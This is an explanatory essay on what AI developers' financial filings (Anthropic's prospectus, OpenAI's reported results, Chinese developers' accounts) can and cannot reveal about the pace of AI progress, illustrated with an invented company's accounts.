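# Whether AI developers' financial disclosures are evidence about the pace of AI progress

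## What financial information do AI developers disclose, and what could it be evidence of?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell access to their models and spend heavily on compute, the computing capacity needed to develop and run them.

Anthropic and OpenAI were private for most of their history, and private companies in the United States don't have to publish their accounts. Anthropic published a full set in October 2026, and OpenAI has begun the same process. Outsiders can now look up what a frontier developer earns, what it pays for compute, and how much future capacity it has contracted for. These figures interest people who want to know how fast AI is improving, partly because a dollar means much the same from year to year, while a benchmark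 (a fixed set of tasks used to score models) stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. But accountants prepare these figures for investors. Whether a figure is evidence about technical progress depends on how it became public, what it counts, and which kind of progress is meant.

### How the figures reach the public

The fullest source is the prospectus, which a company must file on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the US public. A prospectus contains annual accounts audited by an outside firm, more recent interim accounts that usually have not had a full audit, a description of the business and a long list of risks. Companies may first submit a confidential draft, which the investment research firm Morningstar describes as a way to get the SEC's feedback. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish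 the prospectus and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors.

Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June, and the public version followed on 26 October. Although the SEC reviews the filing, a notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A second notice says that the information is incomplete and may change. Readers who trust the numbers are therefore relying on the auditor and on the company's fear of being sued.

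Prospectus figures are also old. The newest accounts in the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus covered the six months to 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and were almost four months old when published. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected some readers' suspicion that the company was hiding a weak third quarter, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing, too recently for statements to be prepared to the required standard. An amended filing added the third-quarter results about a week later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

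Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a listed company, it must keep publishing accounts at regular intervals, and the delay before they appear should shrink to weeks.

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential. On 8 June the company said it had submitted a draft, explaining that it expected the news to leak anyway (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not rush to go public, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).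 Under the 15-day rule, it can keep its accounts private until shortly before it starts selling shares.

A few other developers belong to listed companies. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, went public in June, and Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have published accounts for many years. AI development is one part of a much larger business at each of these companies, so outsiders have to separate it from rockets or advertising before they can learn much from the totals. Of the accounts available, Anthropic's are the least mixed with other business.

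Counterparty filings are filings by investors, suppliers or customers that contain information about a developer. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and rents compute to it, and reports the investment in its quarterly filings. InterCapital, an investment firm, notes that the public learned of Anthropic's three main compute deals from Anthropic or its partners. Under some accounting methods, an outsider can calculate a developer's results from an investor's filing. If an investor owns a quarter of a developer and books $1 billion as its share of the developer's loss, the developer lost about $4 billion. Under other methods, the investor records only changes in the value of its stake, which reflect what people will pay for the shares and can't be used to calculate the developer's costs. Companies usually publish counterparty filings within about six weeks of a quarter's end. The auditor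 checks the investor's or supplier's books, in which the developer may be a small entry.

Companies announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue (usually one month's) scaled up to a year, much sooner than they publish accounts. At the start of June 2026, about five months before the public could see Anthropic's accounts for that spring, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion in May. No outsider has to check such figures. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, notes that run-rate is not a measure under US accounting rules and that companies define it differently. Some annualise bookings (orders that customers have signed for) instead of revenue. It also links Anthropic's two 2026 figures, $14 billion in February and $47 billion in May, to funding rounds, which means the company published them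 while it was selling shares. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. A change in what was being counted seems far more likely than the loss of that much business in a month.

Some financial information is leaked from the presentations that companies raising money show to prospective investors, which contain forecasts, margins and cost breakdowns the companies would never announce. Reporters can confirm that a document is genuine but can seldom confirm that its numbers are right, and their reports often omit its definitions. A leak may come out months late or well before the official version. Anthropic's third-quarter results reached the press before the company filed them. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave revenue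 of $16.8 billion and an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%. Rijo reported that the amended filing showed revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which works out to a margin of about minus 3%. The early revenue figure was close, but the early margin had the opposite sign because an adjusted margin excludes whichever costs the company chooses.

### The accounts of an invented developer

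The terms are easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose that a company named Larch AI sells access to one model and has these results for a year:

| Line | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 |
| Inference for customers | −400 |
| Gross profit | 600 |
| R&D compute | −700 |
| Staff, sales and other costs | −200 |
| Operating loss | −300 |

The top line is recognised revenue, which is what accounting rules allow the company to count for the period. If a customer pays in December for a twelve-month subscription, the company counts only a twelfth of the money as that year's revenue. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost rises with use. Subtracting the cost of inference from revenue leaves $600 million, so Larch has a gross margin of 60%, which is the share of revenue that remains after the direct cost of serving customers.

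Training produces the model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers using huge amounts of data. Larch pays for training before the model earns anything. In these accounts, training falls under R&D compute, along with the experiments and data generation that precede it. The final training run, which produces the released model, might account for only $100 million of the $700 million. After all its costs, Larch has lost $300 million, an operating margin of minus 30%.

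Now suppose that in the following year Larch makes no better model but doubles its number of customers. Revenue rises to $2,000 million and inference costs to $800 million. Other costs stay the same, so the company earns $300 million. Its operating margin rises from minus 30% to plus 15% entirely because of diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more users and uses. Suppose instead that Larch's researchers had found something promising and the company had doubled its R&D compute, with no new customers. It would have lost $1,000 million. Someone who read profit as a sign of progress and loss as a sign of stagnation would be wrong in both cases.

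If sales climbed through the first year and December alone brought in $130 million, Larch could multiply that month by twelve and announce a run-rate of $1.56 billion. That would be more than 50% above the revenue in its accounts, though both figures would be accurate. Anthropic's run-rate was $47 billion in May 2026, and its recognised revenue for the whole first half of the year was $16.3 billion, which can both be correct in a company growing that fast.

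The table omits compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease future computing capacity. Companies disclose these separately, and most of the money becomes a cost only when the capacity arrives. Anthropic's commitments were $895.4 billion in the amended filing, according to Rijo. Such a figure reflects what managers believed they would need when they signed and what suppliers were willing to promise them.

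### Four things that "the pace of progress" can mean

"AI progress" most often refers to what the best models can do, such as how hard a proof they can find or how long a task they can complete alone. Financial accounts don't measure this. The closest items are R&D compute and compute commitments, which are both inputs. A developer can double its spending with little improvement in its models, or find a better method without spending more. Revenue is a poor substitute because a model earns nothing from customers until the developer releases it.

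Progress can also mean that a given ability gets cheaper. Here the accounts come closer, because gross margin links the price of a product to the cost of providing it:

cost per unit = price per unit × (1 − gross margin)

If Larch charges $10 for a batch of answers at a gross margin of 60%, the batch costs it $4 to produce. If a year later it charges $5 for equally good answers at the same margin, the cost has fallen to $2. Because the cost can halve while the margin stays the same, the margin is useful only together with a price and some assurance that the answers are equally good. Even then, the calculation applies a company-wide margin to one product, which may be very inaccurate for a developer that sells several.

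A third meaning is how useful deployed models are to their users. Revenue is the obvious figure to use, though revenue from existing customers would be better, since firms seldom keep paying more each month for something that does not help them. But revenue also depends on diffusion, as Larch's second year showed, and on competition. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this largely to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practice, and also mentions problems over data retention and a possible summer lull. If he is right, the slowdown is weak evidence about AI as a whole, because a company's growth can slow while its models improve if a competitor's models improve more.

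Finally, people who worry about AI accelerating its own development want to know how fast research moves inside the companies. Spending on R&D compute and research staff is relevant. A shift from salaries towards compute might hint that AI is doing more of the research, but it might equally mean that chips became more expensive. Financial accounts also don't record discoveries. The text of a prospectus may be more informative than its tables. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. However, this describes what the company intends to do, not how fast its research is progressing.

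The pace of progress can depend on which of these meanings is used. If the best model gains no new abilities in a year but its price falls by 90%, progress is very fast on cost, but there is none on capability. Revenue could rise or fall, depending on how much more people buy at the lower price.

### How strongly a figure counts

Nearly every figure in a developer's accounts is compatible with both fast and slow progress, so showing that a figure fits one hypothesis does little to establish which is true. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the figure is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is.

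Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Larch's models improved a great deal this year and that they hardly changed. Larch then reports that its revenue doubled. The observer judges that this had a 60% chance of happening if the models improved a great deal and a 40% chance if they hardly changed, since a new product can gain customers quickly without improving. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds of one to one by this ratio gives new odds of three to two, so the observer should raise the chance that the models improved a great deal only from 50% to 60%.

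A less striking fact could be stronger evidence. Suppose Larch raised its price by a third and kept all its customers. The observer gives this a 20% chance if the models improved and a 5% chance if they did not. The ratio is then 4, and from the same starting point, the probability that the models improved rises to 80%. These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about them for real companies, but they will at least be disagreeing about specific probabilities.

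Likelihood ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Anthropic's run-rate for May and its recognised revenue for the first half of the year both reflect May's sales, so multiplying their ratios would count those sales twice.

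## What do the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show?

Anthropic has filed its accounts with a regulator, while OpenAI's have reached the public only through reporters, and in far less detail. Between them, the October prospectus and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cover the first nine months of 2026. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue ÷ compute | Operating result |
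|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4,731 | ≈ 3,390 | ≈ 1.40 | ≈ −1,667 |
| Second quarter | 11,555 | ≈ 5,555 | 2.08 | +974 |
| Third quarter | 16,956 | 9,863 | 1.72 | −567 |
| Nine months | 33,242 | 18,808 | ≈ 1.77 | −1,260 |

The figures without a ≈ are Anthropic's own, as reproduced by Rijo and in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm. The others are calculated from these. Dividing second-quarter revenue by the ratio of 2.08 gives a compute expense of about $5,555 million. Anthropic's compute expense for the whole first half was $8,945 million, which leaves about $3,390 million for the first quarter and gives a ratio of 1.40. Rounding in the 2.08 changes the first-quarter ratio by less than 0.01 either way. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so its operating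 loss in the first quarter was $1,667 million.

Anthropic's reported figures are consistent with one another. Revenue for the three quarters adds up to the nine-month total to the last million, and so does compute expense for the first half and third quarter. The profit margins allow a looser check. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives adjusted operating margins of minus 13% for the first quarter and 19% for the second. Applied to the revenue in the table, these margins imply an adjusted profit of about $1.58 billion for the half-year, and Anthropic reported $1.6 billion. This consistency doesn't show that the underlying entries are right, and the interim statements are unaudited, as Rijo points out.

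Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4,585 million, less than it took in during the first quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, its compute cost $4,381 million and its revenue was $2,545 million. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

### The compute efficiency ratio

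Anthropic calls the fourth column of the table its compute efficiency. A ratio of 2.08 means the company took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure for any purpose, including research. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reasonably treats the ratio as a sign of operating leverage, the ability to increase sales faster than costs. Despite its name, the ratio doesn't measure how efficiently the machines or the models work.

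Larch AI, the invented developer with $1,000 million of revenue, $400 million of inference costs and $700 million of R&D compute, has a ratio of 0.91. If it doubles its customers without improving its model, the ratio rises to 1.33. If it keeps the same customers and doubles its R&D compute, the ratio falls to 0.56, even if the extra research produces a much better model the following year. A developer could greatly raise its ratio by stopping research.

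Anthropic's real ratio of revenue to infrastructure cost was about 0.50 in the first half of 2025 and 0.68 in the third quarter. Tully gives 0.69 for the fourth quarter but also writes that the company collected 67 cents per dollar of infrastructure cost, so one of these figures is presumably wrong. The ratio then doubled to about 1.40 in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue rose from $2.04 billion to $4.73 billion between those two quarters, while the compute bill rose by only 11% to 15%, depending on which of Tully's figures is right.

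Anthropic could have more than doubled its sales on so little extra compute in several ways. It might have moved machines from research to serving customers, or it might already have been paying for machines that were partly idle until demand grew. Customers might have switched to more expensive models. Or Anthropic might have found ways to produce each answer more cheaply. Only the last of these is direct technical progress, though a switch to more expensive models could be an indirect sign of it. Several of these probably happened at once, and the quarterly totals don't show how much each contributed.

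The ratio also leaves out about half of the company's costs. Operating costs other than compute were roughly $3.0 billion in the first quarter, $5.0 billion in the second and $7.7 billion in the third. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so even without unusual items the third-quarter figure is more than $1 million per employee for three months, which is too much to be pay alone. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, and the cut those companies keep presumably makes up some of the other costs. A dollar of marketplace sales adds as much to the compute efficiency ratio as a dollar from a direct customer, even though Anthropic keeps less of it.

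### Why the company lost $80.7 billion and took in cash

The most widely reported number in the prospectus was the net loss of $80.748 billion for the first six months of 2026, which Nolan calls one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history. Over the same period, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

Almost all of the loss comes from the convertible notes Anthropic issued to raise money. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, or that turns into shares when some event occurs, such as a stock market listing. If the terms fix the number of shares the lender gets, the note becomes more valuable whenever the shares do. Anthropic carries its notes at fair value, an estimate of what they are worth today, and has to record any increase as an expense.

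Suppose Larch borrowed $50 million through notes that will convert into 5% of its shares. At a company valuation of $1 billion, the notes are worth $50 million. Investors then value Larch at $3 billion. The notes are now worth $150 million, so Larch reports a loss of $100 million, even though it has paid nobody. Its existing shareholders own slightly less of the company than they would without the notes, but their part is worth nearly three times as much as before.

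Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, according to Sacra. The resulting charge for the half-year was $72.388 billion, which EconoTimes attributes to convertible notes (loans that can convert into shares), simple agreements for future equity (promises of shares without a loan) and derivative liabilities (obligations whose size depends on some other price). The operating loss accounts for another $693 million of the net loss. The remaining $7.7 billion or so must also come from outside operations, from items such as interest, tax and other financing costs.

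The pattern repeated on a smaller scale in the third quarter, when the same kind of charge made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss. It also appeared in 2025. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus showed a net loss of $42 billion for that year, including a $34 billion accounting charge.

Mowshowitz dismisses the $80 billion loss, arguing that the notes have in effect already converted. His stronger point is that Anthropic, by his count, has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion. Sacra puts the amount raised at about $125 billion, which would mean Anthropic holds more than investors ever gave it. The two totals probably count different things. With either total, Anthropic could not have this much left if it had really spent $104 billion more than it earned in nine months.

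The charge is therefore no evidence about technology. Its size depends on how much the shares rose and how many notes were outstanding. A rival with identical models and an identical valuation would have recorded no charge if it had raised all its money by selling ordinary shares. The valuation may have risen because investors expected better AI, but it was already public from the funding rounds and can be used as evidence directly. Counting the loss as well would count investors' opinion twice.

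Anthropic's operations lost $693 million but produced $3.93 billion in cash. About $2.3 billion of the difference is stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The other $2.3 billion or so is probably mostly timing, since some customers pay in advance and some bills fall due after the quarter ends. Such timing gains are common in fast-growing companies and can reverse when growth slows.

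Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the half-year because it has mostly rented its compute. Rent counts as an expense in the period when the capacity is available, whereas the price of a purchased chip becomes an expense over the years the company expects to use it. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some chips and install them in dedicated data centres. As it does so, it will spend cash well before the cost appears as compute expense, so the quarterly expense will become a poorer guide to how much the company is spending on capacity.

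### The third-quarter loss

In the amended filing, Anthropic blames its return to an operating loss "primarily" on two items. One is $5.0 billion of compute obtained under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The other is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

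Anthropic's operating result fell by $1.54 billion between the second and third quarters, and the donation charge was larger than the whole fall. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter. Press coverage has nevertheless concentrated on compute, which is all that Rijo's headline mentions. Donation matching has no bearing on AI progress, and the operating loss depended largely on when the charge was recorded, so the loss is little evidence about the pace of that progress.

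The short-term compute contributed to the operating loss, but by less than its full $5.0 billion cost. Anthropic would have needed most of that capacity anyway, so the unusual cost is the premium it paid over its normal rate. Anthropic does not state the premium, but if it was 13%, the company would have saved about $570 million by paying its normal rate for the same machines. That is enough to erase the operating loss, even with the donations included. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more" suggests a premium well above 13%.

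With the same third-quarter revenue, Anthropic's compute efficiency ratio would have stayed at 2.08 if the company had spent $8.15 billion on compute instead of $9.86 billion. A premium of about 52% on the expensive capacity would explain the entire difference, assuming that the second quarter included none of that capacity. If the premium was 25%, removing it would raise the ratio only to 1.91, and something else would have to explain the rest of the decline.

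Price cuts account for part of the rest. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise the third-quarter ratio from 1.72 to 1.78. The adjusted ratio is probably too high, because some customers presumably used more once prices fell.

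Because of the premium, growth in spending can overstate growth in a developer's compute. Anthropic's compute expense rose 78% in one quarter, but if much of the increase went toward higher prices per machine, its capacity grew by less. Capacity would have grown by about 60% at a premium of 25%, and by about 47% at a premium of 52%. Revenue also grew by 47%. These estimates assume that the multi-year rate did not change between the quarters, which may not be exactly true.

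It is less clear why Anthropic needed so much capacity at short notice. It may have gained more customers than it had planned for, or its researchers may have wanted to run more experiments, and the price of the contracts would be the same in either case. Nolan suggests that the experience helps explain why the company has since committed to so much long-term capacity.

The quarter looks less dramatic in the adjusted figures, which exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, while adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The leaked adjusted margin of 11% was therefore either wrong or calculated using another definition.

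### What the prospectus leaves out

Readers interested in AI progress would like to know how much Anthropic spends on training and how much on inference, what margin it earns on its models, and what each model costs to develop and run. The prospectus gives some information on the first of these. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing splits the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3.0 billion, went to serving customers.

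This split is by purpose, so it doesn't match the split between training and inference. Researchers train new models, but they also run finished ones, for example to generate data or to test what a model can do. That computing is technically inference, but it belongs under R&D. The R&D total also doesn't show what any released model cost to train.

Anthropic does not seem to report a gross margin. Sacra warns that the compute efficiency ratio does not establish one, because the ratio covers much more than serving customers, and Sacra offers no other figure. The layout of the accounts also suggests that no margin is reported. Companies that report a gross profit usually leave the direct cost of what they sell out of their operating expenses. Nolan gives Anthropic's total operating expenses for the third quarter as $17.5 billion. Subtracting that from revenue of $17.0 billion gives the operating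 loss, so the total must already include the cost of serving customers. An outsider can still estimate a margin from the split that Downing describes, but the result depends on what else counts as a direct cost, such as the marketplaces' share of each sale.

Costs for individual models also seem to be undisclosed, since Sacra's long summary doesn't include them and is unlikely to have left them out. Prices are public. Sacra lists them per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. For text that the model writes, the price is $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Fable might cost five times as much to run as Sonnet, or Anthropic might be charging five times as much because customers will pay it.

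Anthropic has released related information outside its accounts. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers, which the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor. These measurements would be more useful for judging progress than anything in the income statement, but a snapshot on a company's website does not carry the legal liability of a prospectus.

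### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public before its prospectus did. Ed Zitron, a writer known for his scepticism about the AI business, published figures from them, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises the figures and classes them as "reported, not filed". This classification is sensible because an auditor has checked the figures, but OpenAI has not put them in a public prospectus.

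OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. As at Anthropic, the difference of $39.5 billion came from items outside operating revenue and costs, so it was not the cost of running or developing models. Revaluations of financing instruments are the most likely explanation for most of it, because both companies' valuations were rising sharply.

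About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close to half of the entire $34 billion. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing what a company sells, so OpenAI's statement includes the cost figure needed to calculate its gross margin. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, and the payments show how much of OpenAI's spending depended on a single supplier's terms. They are an imperfect measure of compute because OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue and bought some compute elsewhere.

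### OpenAI's results for 2026

No audited figures exist yet for 2026, but OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter results in November, and several outlets obtained them. Revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter, to $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The article attributes the rise to demand for newer models and business products.

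Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that operating losses topped $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) more carefully describes the loss as adjusted, and explains that the dollar figure is calculated from the margin reported by the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted margin was minus 109%, which on revenue of $10 billion gives a loss of $10.9 billion.

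A Chinese report on the same story, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), lists $2.6 billion of stock-based pay that the adjusted third-quarter loss excluded. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. The report also gives an adjusted margin of minus 150% for the second quarter. Dividing that quarter's $10.1 billion loss by 1.5 gives revenue of about $6.7 billion, which is consistent with growth of nearly 50% in the third quarter.

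OpenAI's loss therefore grew in dollars but shrank as a share of sales. Neither change is informative about its models without a breakdown of the costs, which the published reports of these results don't include.

### Which lines can be compared

The two companies can best be compared for the third quarter of 2026, where the figures, in billions of dollars, are:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
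|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | ≈ +2.5 | ≈ −10.9 |
| Stock-based pay | ≈ 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Operating result including stock-based pay | −0.6 | ≈ −13.5 |

The two companies' revenues are only partly comparable. OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was 70% higher. The companies record sales made through cloud providers differently, which could change the size of that lead. Their customers also differ. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by usage. Business customers had only recently begun to provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and consumers still provided much of the rest.

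The operating result in dollars is safer to compare, because recording a cloud provider's cut as both revenue and cost doesn't change it. The adjusted results first need to be put on the same basis, since Anthropic's excludes charitable contributions as well as stock-based pay. Counting the $2.0 billion of donation matching as a cost would cut Anthropic's adjusted profit to about $0.5 billion, still more than $11 billion better than OpenAI's result. The gap is recent. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's operations cost about $2.80 for each dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI's $2.60 for the full year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs had fallen to $1.03 per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's, including stock-based pay, were about $2.35.

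Net losses aren't worth comparing, because they mostly reflect each company's financing. To compare gross margins, outsiders would have to estimate Anthropic's cost of revenue themselves.

Compute spending is the item in the accounts that matters most for progress, because it pays for research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic started from a lower base. Its compute bill for 2025 works out at a little over $7 billion, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft that year were probably more than twice as much. The expensive short-term contracts inflate Anthropic's latest figure, so its computing capacity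 has grown somewhat more slowly than its spending.

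## What do the accounts say about the cost of developing a model?

Anthropic's compute bill pays for research as well as for answering customers, so the total doesn't show what it costs to develop a model. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published accounts that separate the two. Both companies listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, and their prospectuses covered part of 2025 in detail. Epoch AI set these figures beside an estimate for Anthropic that it built from press reports. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

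| 2025 | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (nine months) | Z.ai (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| R&D compute as a share of expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |

The totals leave out financing costs and changes in the fair value of financial liabilities. Such fair-value changes account for most of Anthropic's very large net loss.

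R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies. For every dollar spent on inference, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on R&D compute, MiniMax $3.70 and Z.ai $20. These ratios depend heavily on sales, so a developer's R&D share can fall simply because it gains customers. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in six months and spent $9 million on inference to earn it. Excluding inference, R&D compute makes up 59% of expenses at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai, so the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai nearly disappears.

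The shares also don't show how much the companies' spending differs in scale. At the rates in the table, Z.ai would have spent about $370 million on R&D compute in a full year and MiniMax about $190 million. Anthropic spent roughly 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai's real total is probably somewhat higher. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, although the company also owns and leases some machines.

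### How solid the Anthropic figures are

The Anthropic column is weaker than the other two because its figures don't come from a set of accounts. Epoch started from a December 2025 article in The Information, which reported the company's "optimistic" projection for the year as revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Adding the two gives expenses of $9.7 billion. The article also put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, which Epoch treats as R&D compute.

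Epoch deduced the other two cost figures. The article reported a gross margin of 40%, so Epoch assumed that the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, was all spent on inference. The $2.9 billion for staff and other costs is what was left, so any error in the other figures affects it too. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

Anthropic's prospectus has since confirmed the revenue figure to within 2%. Anthropic's total compute expense for 2025, calculated from the prospectus, was $7.3 billion or $7.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for R&D compute and inference in Epoch's table. The gap is fairly small, and part of it may be infrastructure that belongs in neither category.

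Total expenses are less certain. The 2025 net loss that Dina reported is about $8 billion without the accounting charge. If all of that loss had come from operations, expenses would have been about $12.6 billion, and the $4.1 billion of R&D compute would be 33% of expenses instead of 42%. Some of the loss probably came from interest and other financing costs, so the true share may be between 33% and 42%.

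By the split that Downing took from the prospectus, Anthropic spent at least $6.0 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute for purposes other than serving customers, mostly R&D. That was about 35% of its operating expenses for the period. At that rate Anthropic would spend about $12 billion in a year, nearly three times Epoch's figure for 2025. The prospectus therefore gives no strong reason to reject Epoch's picture of 2025, but Anthropic now spends far more on research than the table shows.

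### Why a model has no single cost

Each of these figures is what a company spent on research during a period, not the cost of a model. Dividing that spending among models requires choices that accounting rules don't specify.

Larch AI, the invented developer, spent $700 million on R&D compute in the year it produced its model. Suppose the money went to these purposes:

| Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|
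| Final training run | 100 |
| Experiments to choose the model's design | 150 |
| Generating training data for it | 50 |
| A different model that the company abandoned | 100 |
| General research that two later models will also use | 300 |

Someone who already had Larch's code, data and settings could train the model again for $100 million. Larch would have saved $300 million by never starting the model, because it would also have avoided paying for the experiments and data. Including the abandoned model brings the cost to $400 million. Researchers might argue for including it, since the failure may have taught them what to avoid. Adding a third of the general research brings the cost to $500 million. A rival that had to discover everything for itself might need to spend the full $700 million, plus its researchers' salaries and any payments for data. All of these are reasonable answers to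 "what did the model cost?", and the largest is more than seven times the smallest.

The general research is the hardest part to allocate, because its value outlasts the model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates how much longer it lasts, using weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. It estimates that a version keeps about 4% of its value after a year, while the capability that an AI developer carries into its next versions keeps between 50% and 61%. Versions probably lose value more slowly among large firms with long contracts, which can't switch as easily. According to the paper, no AI developer discloses how much of its development spending goes to the version and how much to lasting capability. Without that split, an outsider can't tell how much of Larch's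 $300 million belongs to the current model.

The best-known example of a narrow figure being read as a total comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company calculated a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote that this excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. Many commentators nevertheless took $5.6 million as the whole cost of building a model that could compete with the best American ones. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, partly because investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips.

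DeepSeek's number was a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final training run. It was the same kind of figure as Larch's $100 million, but commentators compared it with other companies' equivalents of the $700 million.

### How much of the money goes to final runs

The difference between those two amounts is large at real companies too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced. Another $1.8 billion went to inference. That excludes what Microsoft presumably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so total inference spending on those models was higher than OpenAI's accounts showed.

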